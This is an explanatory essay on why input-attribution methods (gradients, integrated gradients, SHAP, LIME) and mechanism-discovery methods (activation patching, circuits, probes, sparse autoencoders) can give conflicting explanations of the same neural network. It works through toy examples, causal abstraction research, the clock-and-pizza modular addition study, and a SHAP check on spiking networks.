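# When input attribution and mechanism discovery give conflicting explanations of the same model

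## What the two kinds of explanation measure

Input attribution and mechanism discovery are two families of methods for explaining what a neural network does. Input attribution scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by how much it contributed to one output. Mechanism discovery switches off or replaces parts inside the network to find which of them produce a behaviour and how. Engineers use both to debug models, auditors use them to look for bias and hidden shortcuts, and a developer may cite either as evidence that a system is safe to release. When people apply both to the same model, the results can differ, sometimes because one explanation is wrong and sometimes because both are right but the reader has mistaken them for answers to the same question.

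*VRLLM* (2026), a paper on turning language models into classifiers for tabular data, distinguishes three approaches: attribution measures what a feature contributes to a prediction, component analysis identifies which internal parts compute it, and probing tests what information an internal representation carries. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that attribution and component analysis both use perturbations, gradients or linear approximations, and differ mainly in what they score. Their results are easy to confuse because nearly the same arithmetic can produce a score for a word or a score for an internal part.

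### The parts of a model

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a score for one possible answer. An input feature $x_i$ is one component of the input. A neural network computes $f$ in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The intermediate numbers for a particular input are called activations. The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ alone changes.

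Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. At every token position it carries forward a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it:

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r'_\ell)$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $r'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention part has added its output (the formula omits a rescaling step). The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can remove or swap one head's contribution and observe the effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability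 for AI safety, names this additive structure as one reason transformers suit mechanistic analysis.

One very small function can carry all the methods below:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Two smoke detectors share one alarm. Either detector is enough to set it off, and a second one adds nothing. The input to explain is $(1,1)$, where both detectors have fired and the output is 1, and the comparison point is $(0,0)$, where the output is 0. A network can compute this function with a single hidden unit, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and the output $f = 1 - h$. The unit is on only when neither detector has fired, and it keeps the alarm silent. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used this example to show a weakness of earlier attribution methods.

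### Input attribution

Gradient saliency for image classifiers goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

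$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. For the alarm at $(1,1)$, the sum of the inputs is 2, far past the point where the function levels off, so the saliency of each input is 0. This is correct, because the alarm sounds exactly as before if either reading drops from 1 to 0.99.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regarded such zeros as a defect. They compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. If the two differ in a single feature and yield different outputs, they argued, that feature must get a non-zero score, and the plain gradient breaks this rule wherever the function has gone flat. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient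 along the straight path from baseline to input and multiplies by the difference:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

On the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the inputs are $(\alpha, \alpha)$ and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each partial derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so each detector scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. IG scores add up to this difference in general, a property called completeness. IG also gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal steps differ.

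Shapley values come from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which set $S$ of employees turns up for work. An employee's Shapley value is the amount by which profit rises when that person walks in, averaged over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. For a model with $d$ features, where $N$ is the set of all of them and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present,

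$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the alarm, whichever detector arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0. There are two orders, so each detector gets 0.5.

IG and Shapley agree here but can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. IG assigns the entire output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley splits the credit equally because the output stays at zero unless both inputs change from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

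A company can run with an employee absent, but most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose what replaces it. Chen and colleagues distinguish three main choices. Baseline Shapley values substitute a fixed reference value. Marginal values average over replacements from the data, regardless of the remaining features. Conditional values average only over replacements that are likely given the remaining features, so they can credit a feature the model never uses. The choice matters even for a linear model. In one of their examples, a model takes height, weight and gender, and the baseline is all zeros. The same man's gender scores 0 if the data code male as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if they code male as 1.

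Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They aim to compute the conditional version, in which $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the features in $S$. Exact computation requires every subset of features, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics by Sarpong and Commey (2026), puts the practical limit at about 20 features for models in general. SHAP software therefore mostly estimates the values. KernelSHAP, the best-known variant, switches off random sets of features, records the outputs and fits a weighted linear regression. The weights are chosen so that a fit over all possible sets would give the exact Shapley values. By default, KernelSHAP also treats absent features as independent of present ones, so it estimates the marginal version.

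LIME is a year older than SHAP and simpler in conception. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies of the input with random words or image patches removed, run the model on every copy, and fit a small linear model $g$ to the results. Copies close to the original count for more. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z'$ lists which components a copy still has, $z$ is the copy itself and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. A cap on the number of components keeps the explanation short, and the coefficients of $g$ are the scores. In one of their tests a classifier separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it leaned on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

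For the alarm there are only four possible copies. If all four count equally, a linear model with a constant term gives each detector a coefficient of 0.5. If every removed input halves a copy's weight, each detector gets one third. As the weight concentrates further on the nearest copies, the coefficients fall towards 0. LIME's coefficients therefore shift from IG's values towards the gradient's as the user narrows the neighbourhood.

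The most direct method is ablation, which means removing an input and measuring how the output changes. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives a procedure for text: run the model and note the probability of its output, mask one token, run it again, and take the drop as that token's score. Removing either detector from the alarm leaves the output at 1, so each scores 0. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. The notes describe ablation as the ground truth for checking other methods. IG would fail this test because removing its top-scoring input changes nothing, even though IG has computed exactly what its definition requires. The mismatch arises because the inputs are redundant. Each is enough by itself, so removing one at a time doesn't reveal the effect of either. The notes also warn that a high attribution score does not prove a token necessary.

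### Mechanism discovery

Inside a network, ablation means overwriting an activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measuring the change in output. An activation in a language model may carry the language of the text, its topic and the fact in question all at once, in which case ablation can't separate their effects. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend swapping in an activation from another run of the model instead. Their example is a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

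1. Pick a second prompt that differs in one respect only, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP, with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has shifted from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every part of interest.

A part that handles the landmark will show an effect, but a part that only detects English text will not, since both prompts are in English. A patching result therefore covers only what differs between two particular prompts, or two sets of prompts.

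The direction of the swap also matters. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run, which lacks the behaviour, into the clean run, which shows it, and tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two parts is enough, as with the detectors, noising one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both parts, noising either one disrupts it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. The first case occurs in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention heads that take over when researchers disable the head that normally does the job, and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. The net effect alone would have reflected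 about 30% of the original head's contribution.

In the alarm network, the clean run on $(1,1)$ has $h = 0$ and the corrupted run on $(0,0)$ has $h = 1$. Copying $h = 1$ into the clean run changes the output from 1 to 0, and copying $h = 0$ into the corrupted run changes it from 0 to 1. The hidden unit is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the difference between the two runs. Zero ablation at $(1,1)$ has no effect, because $h$ is already 0 there. Mean ablation sets $h$ to 0.25, its average over the four combinations of on and off, which lowers the output to 0.75. Three reasonable interventions on the same unit thus give effects of 0, 0.25 and 1. The value $h = 0.25$ never occurs when each detector is either on or off. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for swapping activations between real inputs to avoid this problem, since zeros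 and averages may take a model too far from the activations it can really have.

Patching every part of a large model takes many runs, so attribution patching estimates the results from one gradient calculation. It multiplies the change a swap would make to an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. For $h$, the estimate is $(1 - 0) \times (-1) = -1$, which is exact because the output depends linearly on $h$.

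A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is supposed to be enough to produce a behaviour. The usual search starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, keeps the ones that matter and works backwards from there. In the alarm, it would keep the connection from $h$ to the output. Suppose it then tests the two connections into $h$ in turn and permanently removes any that makes no difference. At $(1,1)$, it removes the first detector because the second is enough, then keeps the second because it is now needed. A search in the opposite order keeps the first detector instead. Each circuit reproduces the output at $(1,1)$ but leaves out one of the network's two detectors.

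A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, without intervening on the network, to predict some property, such as whether a word is a plural noun. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information. A probe on $h$ can tell without error whether any detector has fired. If we add a second hidden unit that copies $x_1$ and give it an outgoing weight of zero, a probe will read $x_1$ from that unit perfectly, but no change to the unit can affect the alarm. *VRLLM* makes the same distinction between a signal that is present and one the model depends on.

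Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deal with a different obstacle, which is that single neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network. Its makers collect activations $a$ from one place in the model over a large body of text, and train an encoder $E$ that turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers $z = E(a)$, together with a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the activation from the list. Training minimises

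$$\|a - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so that only a few features out of many thousands are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active, guess what it stands for, and strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. They need this test because, as Barez and colleagues note, many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role. In the alarm, an SAE has little to separate, since $h$ is one number with one meaning, "no smoke". At $(1,1)$ that feature is inactive, so a list of active features would be empty, even though the unit controls the output by being off.

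### The results side by side

| Method | Result for the alarm at (1,1) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 for each input | Would a slight change in this input move the output? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 for each input | How does the rise from 0 to 1 divide if both inputs grow together? |
| Shapley value, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 for each input | How much does this input add, averaged over both orders of arrival? |
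| LIME | Between 0 and 0.5 for each input, depending on the weighting | What linear rule best fits the outputs nearby? |
| Removing one input | No change | Does the output need this input while the other is present? |
| Removing both inputs | Output falls by 1 | Does the output need at least one of them? |
| Patching $h$ from the (0,0) run | Output falls by 1 | Does the difference between the two inputs pass through this unit? |
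| Probe on $h$ | Detects "any input on" without error | Is this information present in the unit? |

Every entry is correct under its method's definition. A landlord who wants to know whether one detector can be removed for repair needs the result for single removals. Two manufacturers who share a bonus for the alarm might use the Shapley value to divide it. An electrician looking for the fault in a silent alarm needs information about $h$, which no input score provides.

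Surveys from 2026 describe the two families in much the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that LIME and SHAP describe how sensitive outputs are to inputs, not the internal mechanism. Barez and colleagues recommend input attribution for triage, debugging and first audits, but consider it insufficient for explaining the internal computation. They say mechanistic analysis supports the strongest claims but is resource-intensive and often incomplete, and that a validated mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

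### Three situations that all get called conflict

Explanations often disagree even when they come from the same family of methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At least three different situations produce a correlation that low, so the figure alone is not enough to determine what went wrong, or whether anything did.

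Often the explanations are answers to different questions, as with all the entries in the table. Sometimes the difference is so small that a report may not mention it. Sarpong and Commey apply IG twice to the function $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, changing only the baseline. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each input scores 0.5. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input changes along the path. Both results are valid, and more computation will not make them agree. The person who needs the explanation has to specify which comparison they care about.

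In other cases two methods aim at the same quantity and one of them estimates it badly. Software cannot evaluate the IG integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at a limited number of points. With five points on the alarm's path, at $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and each detector scores 0.4 instead of 0.5. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the rise in output, which is 1, but they add up to 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. A Shapley estimate from a single random order of arrival is even less accurate, because it gives one detector a score of 1 and the other 0. Both errors shrink as the user adds more points or orders. Other estimates do not improve with more computation. The gradient at $(1,1)$, used to predict the effect of removing both detectors, always predicts no change, while the true change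 is 1.

Finally, an explanation can be false of the model. "The alarm sounded because of the first detector, and would have stayed silent without it" is false, and one run on $(0,1)$ refutes it. "The hidden unit detects that both inputs are on" is also false, because $h$ takes the same value at $(1,0)$ as at $(1,1)$. A false explanation can rest on an accurate score. The gradient at $(1,1)$ is zero for both inputs, so tiny changes to them don't affect the output, but it would be false to conclude that the alarm ignores its detectors. In other cases the score has little to do with what the model learned, as when a saliency map looks much the same after someone randomises the weights. Either way, a false explanation implies that some change to the input or the internals will have a certain effect, and making that change has a different effect.

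## Networks that compute the same sum by different steps

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Input attribution then explains both the same way, while mechanism discovery finds a difference. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compared integrated gradients (IG) and probes with interchange interventions (also called activation patching). Their simplest example is a network that adds three numbers.

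### One sum, two groupings

A network that always returns the correct sum of $x$, $y$ and $z$ could compute it in at least two ways. A "left" network computes $x+y$, stores the result in a hidden unit, and then adds $z$. A "right" network computes $y+z$, stores that, and then adds $x$.

For the input $(1,2,3)$ and the baseline $(0,0,0)$, every partial derivative is 1 along the whole path from the baseline, because the output is the sum of the inputs. IG multiplies each derivative by the distance its input has moved, which gives scores of 1, 2 and 3. These scores don't depend on which two numbers the network added first. The Shapley values are also 1, 2 and 3, because changing an input from 0 to its actual value raises the sum by that value, whatever order the inputs are changed in.

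In an interchange intervention, an experimenter copies the hidden unit's value from a run on a second input, called the source, into the run on $(1,2,3)$. With the source $(7,5,6)$, the left network's hidden unit holds $7+5=12$. The network adds $z=3$ from the original input and returns 15. The right network's hidden unit holds $5+6=11$, so that network adds $x=1$ and returns 12.

| Measurement at (1,2,3) | Left network, (x+y)+z | Right network, x+(y+z) |
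|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| IG scores for x, y, z | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Output after a swap from (7,5,6) | 15 | 12 |
| Output after a swap from (4,5,6) | 12 | 12 |

The source in the last row, taken from the 2021 paper, doesn't separate the two networks. If the source is $(x',y',z')$, the left network returns $x'+y'+z$ after the swap and the right network returns $x+y'+z'$. These are equal whenever $x'-x = z'-z$, and going from $(1,2,3)$ to $(4,5,6)$ raises both $x$ and $z$ by 3. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an informal account of the same research programme, keeps the source $(4,5,6)$ but starts from $(1,3,5)$. The left network then returns 14 and the right network would return 12, so this pair does separate them.

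A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence for a claim about a network's steps. If all the numbers are digits from 0 to 9, 6.7% of the possible pairs of input and source cannot distinguish the left network from the right one. Testing many pairs gives stronger evidence. Stanford AI Lab describes a measure for this, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which a network gives the output that a proposed algorithm predicts. The right network adds correctly 100% of the time, but the claim that its hidden unit holds $x+y$ has an interchange intervention accuracy of only 6.7% over all pairs of digit inputs.

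Probes are less good at telling the two networks apart. In both networks, the input layer holds $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately, so a linear probe can read $x+y$ from it perfectly by giving $x$ and $y$ a weight of 1 and $z$ a weight of 0. The probe would succeed even on the right-hand network, which never computes $x+y$, because the probe does the addition itself.

### Why the scores have to match

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to behave this way. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical scores to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. One argument for the axiom is that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, a task defined without reference to how the network was built. Another is that a network often has more adjustable weights than it needs, so different settings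 of the weights can produce the same function, and the setting that training reaches may depend on the random starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for an explanation to depend on which of these settings training reached.

Plain gradients satisfy the axiom because of the chain rule. If an input $x_i$ affects the output $f$ only through a hidden unit $h$, then

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

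and $h$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Software may calculate the gradient by working backwards through every hidden unit, but the result is the same as if the hidden units were not there. IG only averages such gradients, so it inherits the property.

Not every attribution method has it. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also work backwards through the network, but they replace the gradient at each step with a ratio of finite changes: how far a unit's output moved from its baseline value, divided by how far its input moved. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that these ratios do not, in general, combine by the chain rule. A small case makes the consequence visible. For non-negative inputs, the following two networks compute the same function:

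$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - x_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)$$

At $(3,1)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLift's finite-change rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the network with one ReLU, but 2 and −1 for the network with two.

DeepLift is not implementation invariant. Its scores depend on the network's internal steps, so in a sense they carry information about the mechanism, but they don't describe those steps. Someone who sees only the scores 2 and −1 can't work back to the second ReLU, and can't tell whether a change in scores reflects a change in what the network does or only in how it does it.

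The disagreement over the sum follows from how IG is defined. Using more integration points or another baseline won't remove it, as long as the scores are for the inputs. Matching IG scores are therefore not evidence that the left and right networks "work the same way", because the scores would match whatever steps the networks used to compute the sum.

### Applying IG inside the network

Implementation invariance applies to scores for inputs. IG can also score hidden units, by treating a layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network, but these scores often don't reveal the steps. In the left network at $(1,2,3)$, the final addition receives $x+y=3$ and $z=3$. With a baseline of zero, both get a score of 3, although the first is a sum and the second is a single input.

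One could object that this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, and that another input would separate the two. In other networks no input would. An appendix to the 2021 paper describes a network in which IG cannot tell apart two internal representations with different roles. Multiplication gives a simple illustration of how that can happen. Suppose a network computes $(x+y)\,z$ from two hidden units, $u=x+y$ and $v=z$. On the straight path from a baseline of zero, the units take the values $\alpha u$ and $\alpha v$, so the derivative with respect to $u$ is $\alpha v$, which averages $v/2$. The scores are

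$$\mathrm{IG}_u = u\cdot\frac{v}{2} = \frac{uv}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_v = v\cdot\frac{u}{2} = \frac{uv}{2}$$

for every input whatsoever. At $(1,2,3)$ each unit gets 4.5 out of an output of 9. Swaps separate them at once: copying $u$ from a run on $(7,5,6)$ gives $12\times 3=36$, while copying $v$ gives $3\times 6=18$.

The trouble lies largely in the baseline of zero. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later theoretical paper in the same line of work, shows that IG can reproduce an interchange intervention exactly if the analyst picks the baseline for that purpose. The argument needs only completeness, the rule that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Let $Y$ be the hidden units to be swapped and $y'$ their values in the source run. With $y'$ as the baseline and everything else left as it is,

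$$\sum_{i \in Y} \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f_{Y\leftarrow y'}(x)$$

where $f_{Y\leftarrow y'}(x)$ is the output on input $x$ after someone has set $Y$ to $y'$. Subtracting the IG scores from the ordinary output therefore gives the output after the swap.

In the left network, the hidden unit is 3 on $(1,2,3)$ and 12 on $(7,5,6)$. Its score against that baseline is $(3-12)\times 1=-9$, and subtracting the score from the original output of 6 gives 15. In the right network, the hidden values are 5 and 11, so the score is −6 and the result is 12. Patching produced the same two results. *Causal Abstraction* adds that computing integrals would be an inefficient way to get them, since patching only requires running the network with the new value in place.

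The same gradient formula gives matching scores when it compares the inputs with zero, and different scores when it compares a hidden unit with its value in another run. So the use of gradients does not separate input attribution from mechanism discovery. The formula cannot choose the hidden unit, so someone has to propose that a certain unit holds $x+y$ before there is anything to test.

### Testing steps in a trained language model

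In the sum example we know the steps because we wrote them. Geiger and colleagues also tried interchange interventions on networks that had learned a task from data. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding how two sentences are logically related, such as whether the second follows from the first. Their dataset, the Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference corpus, contains sentences with more than one quantifier, such as "every" or "some". The correct answers come from a tree-shaped logical procedure, which works out the relation between small matching phrases and combines the results until it reaches the full sentences. That tree gives us a precise hypothesis about the steps a network might have learned.

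A model based on BERT, a transformer already trained on a large body of text, got 88.5% of the test set right. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, got 46.3%.

To test the hypothesis, the experimenters pair a variable in the tree with a vector inside the network. They swap that vector between two examples, make the corresponding swap in the tree, and check whether the network now gives the label that the tree predicts. Choosing the vector is difficult because a variable might be stored in one vector, in part of one, or across several, and Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible pairings astronomically large. The group therefore used probes and attribution methods, including IG, as a rough guide. If attribution suggests that a hidden state contributes nothing to the output, it is a poor candidate for any variable in the tree. If a probe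 can read a variable from another state, that state is worth testing. Attribution thus helps narrow the list of candidates, which the experimenters then test with swaps to determine which ones match.

The BERT model turned out to realise parts of the tree's causal structure. The BiLSTM showed none of it.

The BiLSTM gets most of the test set wrong, so it was already very unlikely to follow a procedure that gets everything right, and its contrast with BERT adds little. The result for BERT is more informative, since a model could in principle reach 88.5% through shortcuts that resemble no part of the tree. Even there, a match for some variables doesn't establish whether the model computes the others. Failure to find a match is weaker evidence than success, because the right pairing may not have been tried, though a sufficiently flexible search can also find a match in a network with random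 weights.

### The clock and the pizza

Gradients can sometimes help distinguish mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, $10+3=1$, and they used 59 instead of 12. One network had an ordinary attention layer, and the other had constant attention, which combined the two numbers using weights that didn't depend on what the numbers were. Both learned to answer correctly.

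Both also learned to represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle,

$$\mathbf{E}_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/59$$

for some whole number $k$. (In fact each network used several circles at once, with different values of $k$.) According to the paper, the networks parted ways after that.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, which attention can perform, because $\cos(wa+wb)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. All pairs with a given total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. It does this using absolute values, which ReLU units produce easily. The method cannot tell totals apart when the two points are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then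 always the centre. On a 12-hour face, this happens with 1 and 7 and with 2 and 8, whose totals differ. Using several circles compensates for this problem. When the researchers left the constant-attention network only one circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

A network scores every candidate answer $c$ and picks the highest. For a single circle, the two algorithms give these scores:

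$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula doesn't depend on $c$, so it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. But it shrinks the score for the right answer as $a$ and $b$ move apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues turned this into two measurements. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a score's gradients with respect to $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$. A pizza network uses only the sum $\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b$, so slightly changing either point has the same effect and the gradients match. A clock network multiplies the coordinates, so the effect of changing $\mathbf{E}_a$ depends on where $\mathbf{E}_b$ is. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance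 is low when the score for the right answer depends mainly on $a-b$. It was 0.17 for constant attention and 0.85 for ordinary attention. When the researchers isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

These results are consistent with implementation invariance because the two networks are not functionally equivalent. They choose the same answers but give different scores, so their gradients can differ. An auditor who saw only the chosen answers could not detect the difference. The gradients were useful only because the researchers had already written down two algorithms and could derive what each implied. They treat asymmetry as a requirement of the clock algorithm, so a symmetric gradient rules it out. Symmetry does not by itself establish the pizza algorithm, since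 any algorithm that begins by adding the two points will also have a symmetric gradient.

Two later papers dispute that there are two algorithms at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined one network of each kind and described both as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical result on recovering a number from its remainders. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and said that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle and studied what each group receives. To a good approximation, a neuron in the first layer after attention receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$:

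$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

If the two shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal, this expands to

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

which depends on the inputs only through $\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b$. That is the pizza's starting point. Across hundreds of trained networks the shifts were close to equal under both kinds of attention, and the distributions for the two kinds were almost indistinguishable. The researchers also downloaded a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in what a group of neurons received, and the points formed the same disc.

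For the clock formula above, the similarity between the two gradients is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages zero over all pairs. A pure clock should therefore measure about 0% and a pure pizza 100%, but the network labelled a clock measured 33%. One possible reason is that a gradient with respect to $\mathbf{E}_a$ measures the effect of moving the point slightly, to a position that belongs to no whole number. Two networks could treat all 3,481 real pairs in much the same way and still differ at positions between them. That can't be the full explanation, because distance irrelevance uses only real pairs and it also differed between the networks.

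I think "two different algorithms" is too strong a description given the 2025 evidence, at least for the first layer. The networks still differ measurably, but whether they take different steps depends on how detailed the description of those steps has to be. In the sum example, the grouping determined whether the steps were different. Trained networks have no comparable agreed level of description, and two mechanism analyses can conflict for that reason alone.

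### When an auditor needs the steps

An auditor who asks only about outputs, and knows them for every input that can occur, doesn't need to know the steps that produce them. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 input pairs, which a computer can check in moments, so someone can certify that a network adds correctly without knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza. For questions about credit, the invariance of IG is an advantage, because two suppliers whose products behave identically should get identical reports.

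Large models can't be checked on every input. An auditor who sees two models agree on a test set, which falls far short of showing that they compute the same function, has to judge what they will do on other inputs. Knowing the steps each model takes can help with that judgement. Stanford AI Lab notes that a model can have perfect accuracy on ordinary tests and still fail interchange interventions, which means its solution is unsystematic by the standard of the intended algorithm. The lab argues that if safety or fairness requires that algorithm, ordinary testing has hidden a serious problem. This is a good reason to look further, though a failed intervention does not by itself identify an input on which the model will go wrong.

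Even when two networks are fully equivalent, their steps matter to anyone who plans to read or change the internals. Suppose an operator wants a warning whenever $x+y$ exceeds 10, and builds a monitor that reads the hidden unit. On the input $(6,7,1)$, the left network's unit holds 13 and the monitor goes off. The right network's unit holds 8, so the monitor doesn't go off, although both networks return 14. The operator could not have predicted this from any test of outputs or any IG score for the inputs. The steps also matter to an engineer who edits a hidden unit to correct a fault. Setting the unit to 12 on the input $(1,2,3)$ produces 15 in the left network and 13 in the right.

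A developer who can retrain the model can also train it to use the required steps. In interchange intervention training, the developer performs swaps during training and trains the network to give the same output as the intended algorithm. The sum network would learn to return the right total on $(1,3,5)$, and to return 14 when the unit assigned to $x+y$ receives the value 9 from another run. An auditor can then test the trained network with swaps that the developer did not use.

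## Attribution scores for inputs that do not matter

If no weight connects an input to the rest of a network, changing that input cannot change the output. Anyone who can read the weights can find such inputs, and an attribution method should score them at zero. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) checked whether SHAP does. In their worst result, 57% of the inputs that SHAP scored as relevant had no connection to the rest of the network.

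### Pixels with no connection

Kar and colleagues trained small spiking networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each time step, a unit in a spiking network adds the pulses it receives to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the unit sends a pulse and the total resets to zero. Each network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, and a single hidden layer of 8 to 128 units. Networks for only the digits 1, 5 and 9 used weights of 0 or 1, and networks for all ten digits used −1, 0 or 1. Test accuracy ranged from 85% to 95%. With so few possible weights, a pixel can easily end up with a weight of 0 to every hidden unit.

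The researchers then ran the public SHAP software and counted a pixel as relevant if its score was above a threshold δ or below −δ.

| Samples | Computation time | Share of "relevant" pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 36.95% |

The percentages depend on δ, which the paper doesn't give, so they are not error rates for SHAP in general. A disconnected pixel, however, is irrelevant whatever the value of δ.

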